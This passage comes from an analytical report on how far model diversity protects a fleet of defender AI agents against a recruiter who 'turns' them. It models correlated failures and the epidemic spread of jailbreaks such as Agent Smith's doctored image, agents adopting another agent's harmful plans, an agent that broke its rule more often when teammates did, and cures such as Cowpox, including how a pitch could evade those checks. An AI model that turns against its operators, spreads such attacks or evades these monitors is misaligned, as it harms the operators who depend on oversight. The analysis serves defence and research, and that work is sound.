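| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.00% | 54.1% |

With a beta factor of 0.3, the second family removes 6.5 of the 7 percentage points of risk that diversity can remove, and the third removes most of what is left. Further families barely reduce the chance of a total loss, but they add to the operator's costs and give the recruiter more models to target. Halving each family's chance of turning would reduce the risk that diversity cannot remove from 3% to 1.5%. After the second or third family, an operator who fears a total loss would do better to spend money on making the existing models more robust, or on finding models that share fewer weaknesses.

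These figures are for a single pitch. If a recruiter sends ten different pitches, families that turn stay turned, and nobody steps in, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 65% with one family, 28% with three independent families, and 37% with three families that have a beta factor of 0.3. Diversity still helps, but much less than against one pitch.

The value of 0.3 is only a guess. In other industries, engineers often estimate the beta factor by scoring a checklist of design and operating practices. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted the approach to software in digital control systems and stressed the need to identify what couples the redundant programs. An operator could make a similar checklist for defender AIs, but would have no record of past failures to check it against.

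### When a pitch turns some families but not all

The beta factor leaves out pitches that turn several families without turning all of them. Ordinary errors by language models suggest that the omission is serious. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On average, a model was wrong on 32% of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

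Those 51 items account for about 16% of an average model's errors. If the beta factor were 0.16, the errors of any two models would have a correlation of about 0.11, but Kohli found an average of 0.39. Much of the overlap must therefore have involved several models but not all nine. If pitches behave the same way, a beta factor estimated from cases where every model fails would understate the chance of losing most of a fleet.

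The opposite mistake is also possible. In the earlier example, one pitch in ten turns half of all models and each of the others turns 2%. A beta factor of 0.34, with the same average success rate and correlation between models, gives very different results for the fleet.

| Outcome | The best pitches turn half of all models | A few pitches turn every model |
|---|---|---|
| Most of three families turn | 5.1% | 2.9% |
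| All three families turn | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| All of ten families turn | 0.01% | 2.3% |

Each extra family keeps reducing the chance of a total loss if the best pitches turn only half of all models, but extra families soon stop helping if some pitches turn every model. As in Chen's example, tests of pairs can't distinguish these cases, but an operator could learn a good deal by taking pitches that have turned two families and trying them on all the others. If a strong pitch kept failing on some families, that would be a good reason to add more families.

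Kohli also worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have an average error correlation of φ, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 provide the equivalent of about 2.2 independent votes. Five provide about 2.0, and no number of models with that correlation could provide more than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model was clearly more accurate than the panel. As with Chen's results, adding a sixth or seventh model to a vote would probably help little.

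By a similar calculation, the five models that voted on software packages were equivalent to only about 1.6 independent voters. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation's baseline gives every package the same 8% chance of getting a vote. Models that correctly agree about a cryptographic package are therefore treated as if they shared a bias. Kohli's figure is more reliable because it uses only errors, although an error there meant departing from the answer most of 100 people chose.

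*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that on mathematics and science questions, the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the drop came from switching to another model in the same family, and only a little more came from switching families. In the first table, the correlation is 1 within a family and 0 between independent families. If models' responses to pitches are correlated like their errors on exam questions, a mixed fleet would differ from a uniform one much less than that table suggests. But like the earlier studies of ordinary errors, these measurements did not involve an attacker.

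### When turned agents turn others

So far, the recruiter has pitched every model family directly. If turned agents pass the pitch on, the number of models also affects how far it spreads. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Rausand gives a definition of common-cause failure that excludes cascades, because in them one failure leads to the next.

Hammond and colleagues' example of a doctored image that spreads between agents comes from *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In each round of the paper's simulation, the agents were paired, and one agent in each pair asked a question that the other answered. The questioner picked an image from its memory and showed it to its partner, which stored a copy. The researchers had altered one image so that agents tended to pick it and to produce harmful text when they saw it.

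Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. The image can spread only when a carrier questions an agent that doesn't have it yet, which happens in a share *c*(1 − *c*) of conversations. In such a conversation the image takes hold with probability β, the infection rate, which has nothing to do with the beta factor. A carrier loses the image in any round with probability γ, the recovery rate, for instance because newer images push it out of memory. There are half as many conversations as agents, so the share of carriers changes at the rate

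d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

Growth stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at

*c* = 1 − 2γ/β.

If each exposure has a 0.8 chance of infecting an agent (β) and each infected agent has a 0.1 chance of recovering per round (γ), the infected share of the fleet settles at 75%. If β is no more than twice γ, the image dies out. A larger fleet delays the outbreak only slightly. If every exposure worked and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

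In the simulation with a million agents, the image infected almost all of them within 32 rounds. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues began that run with the image in 1,024 agents instead of one, which shortened the outbreak but hardly affects the conclusion. A more important limitation is that a text message they wrote to persuade agents to produce and spread harmful content infected none of 256 agents. The models were small and are now old, and one message is a poor test of persuasion, but the rapid spread in this study is still evidence about optimised images, not about arguments.

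Gu and colleagues' formula assumes that every agent can catch the image. The following extension to a mixed fleet is a new derivation, not a result from their paper. Suppose that a pitch can turn only a share *s* of the fleet, and that the other agents never turn and never pass it on. A new infection then requires a turned agent to question a susceptible one that has not yet turned, so *c*(*s* − *c*) replaces *c*(1 − *c*). The turned share settles at

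*s* − 2γ/β,

or at zero if this is negative.

| Susceptible share of the fleet | Share that stays turned | Time for the number of turned agents to double at first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 2.3 rounds |
| 50% | 25% | 6.9 rounds |
| 25% | none | never |

These figures again use 0.8 for β and 0.1 for γ. When the operator halves the susceptible share, the turned share falls by two-thirds and the outbreak takes three times as long to double, which gives people more time to notice it.

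If the pitch works on only one of several equal families, the operator needs at least β/(2γ) families, or four in this example, to stop it from persisting. With three, about 8% of the fleet would stay turned. The number of families needed rises quickly if agents rarely recover. *AgentWorm* (2026) projected how a self-spreading attack would move through 40,000 agents. With only sporadic monitoring, about 95% would end up infected even if all ran on the most resistant model in the study. By the formula above, an operator would need about 20 equal families to stop such an attack, which is hardly practical.

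The extension assumes a large fleet in which agents meet at random, the two rates never change, and agents that recover can turn again. Random meetings may be the least realistic of these assumptions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that in networks where a few agents have very many contacts, the infection rate needed for lasting spread falls towards zero. An operator of such a network would need to protect the best-connected agents first. The infection rate may also rise during an outbreak, since Check Point's agent broke its rule more often when more teammates had done so.

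A recruiter can also make more of the fleet susceptible by preparing for several models. Gu and colleagues designed an image to work on two models and tested it on a fleet in which half the agents used one model and half used the other. Nearly all the agents became infected. Using two models gave little protection because close to 100% of the fleet was still susceptible. The agents also all used the same program to pick images from memory, so the two halves of the fleet differed less than they could have.

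### When other families are harder to turn but not immune

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition for spread between families. For each pair of families, it multiplies the rate at which a turned agent in one sends material to agents in the other by the chance that a recipient adopts it, then divides by the sender's recovery rate. The result is how many agents in the second family one turned agent in the first will turn, on average, before it recovers. These numbers form a matrix, and a large outbreak is possible if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. If the families are equal in size and behave alike, that eigenvalue is the number of agents across all families that one turned agent will turn, on average, before it recovers.

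Suppose each turned agent reaches four others at random before it recovers, and turns 60% of those in its own family. The table compares two illustrative rates for turning agents in other families.

| Number of equal families | Agents turned by each turned agent, if 10% of other families' agents turn | The same, if 30% turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
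| Very many | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Four families are enough to stop an outbreak at 10%, but no number is enough at 30%, because the pitch can keep spreading between families. The operator could instead limit contact between agents. If each turned agent reached only 1.5 others, it would turn 0.9 of them on average even in a uniform fleet, so cutting messages could reduce the spread as much as adding three models.

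An operator can limit only the links it knows about. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that two test environments in separate software containers could exchange data over a default network connection. An agent in one could have left material for an agent in the other, even though each environment looked isolated.

They also tested how readily an agent continues inherited harmful work. A modified Qwen model began each of 20 harmful tasks and stopped just before the harmful step. The researchers put this unfinished work into another agent's history and told that agent to continue. In four set-ups, agents carried out the harmful step 40–95% of the time, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. In every set-up, the rate was higher than when agents received the harmful request directly.

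This suggests that agents that rarely misbehave alone may still adopt another agent's bad plan. The adoption rates may be higher than a recruiter could achieve, because the agents found the harmful work in their own history rather than in a stranger's message. Each set-up also ran each task only once per condition. No agent passed the work on to a third, so the experiment doesn't show misbehavior spreading through a fleet.

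### Curing agents during an outbreak

A higher recovery rate also reduces the number of models an operator needs. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the earlier example, stopping the spread takes two families instead of four. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up recovery from Gu and colleagues' attack by enabling a few agents to produce a cure. When one of these protected agents detects a suspicious output, it makes a harmless image that agents choose over the doctored one. The cure then spreads from agent to agent, much as the attack did.

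With four protected agents among 128, more than 95% of the infected agents recovered, and at most 3% of the fleet was still misbehaving by round 50. But around 90% of the agents had been infected at some point, and at the peak, between 55% and 78% were misbehaving. With 16 protected agents, the peak fell to about 40%. If a task fails only when most agents misbehave, 16 protected agents might be enough where four are not. Neither setup would protect a secret that any one agent could leak, because an agent could disclose it before recovering.

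In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object to giving every agent the same cure. The cure spreads because agents prefer it to other images, so they keep picking it and their conversations become alike. Ma and colleagues call this suppression, not recovery, because the agents do not return to normal behaviour. In most of their tests of Cowpox, the variety of images agents picked over 64 rounds was 40–60% of normal. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had also reported that their cure could make conversations monotonous.

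In Ma and colleagues' alternative, each agent checks itself before it talks to others by simulating several conversations in which it plays different characters. If it keeps picking the same image and giving similar answers whatever character it plays, it probably carries a doctored image. It then either deletes its latest image or repeatedly splits its image collection in half to find the harmful one.

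In tests with 128 agents, no more than 5.47% ever became infected, whereas nearly all did under Cowpox in most settings. In one further test on each of four models, no agent became infected. The checks roughly doubled the running time and wrongly flagged about 6–7% of healthy agents. In a separate test, the clean-up removed 97.7% of the doctored images but also about a fifth of the harmless ones. It also failed to preserve the variety of images on one of the four models, where variety fell to 54% of normal by the end.

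The objection to a shared cure is only partly convincing for defender AIs, because an operator might not mind if agents gave similar answers as long as they resisted attacks. The larger problem is that Cowpox leaves agents open to any image designed to win their attention. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues let an attacker build a new doctored image from the cure, the image caused a second, smaller outbreak. A warning that the operator adds to every agent's instructions doesn't depend on that weakness, but a recruiter who obtained the warning could still test pitches against it.

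Local checks avoid reliance on a single shared cure, but if they are identical, they can all miss the same problem. Ma and colleagues' method checks for agents whose answers have become too similar. A pitch that changed an agent's loyalties without making its conversation less varied could pass that check in every copy.
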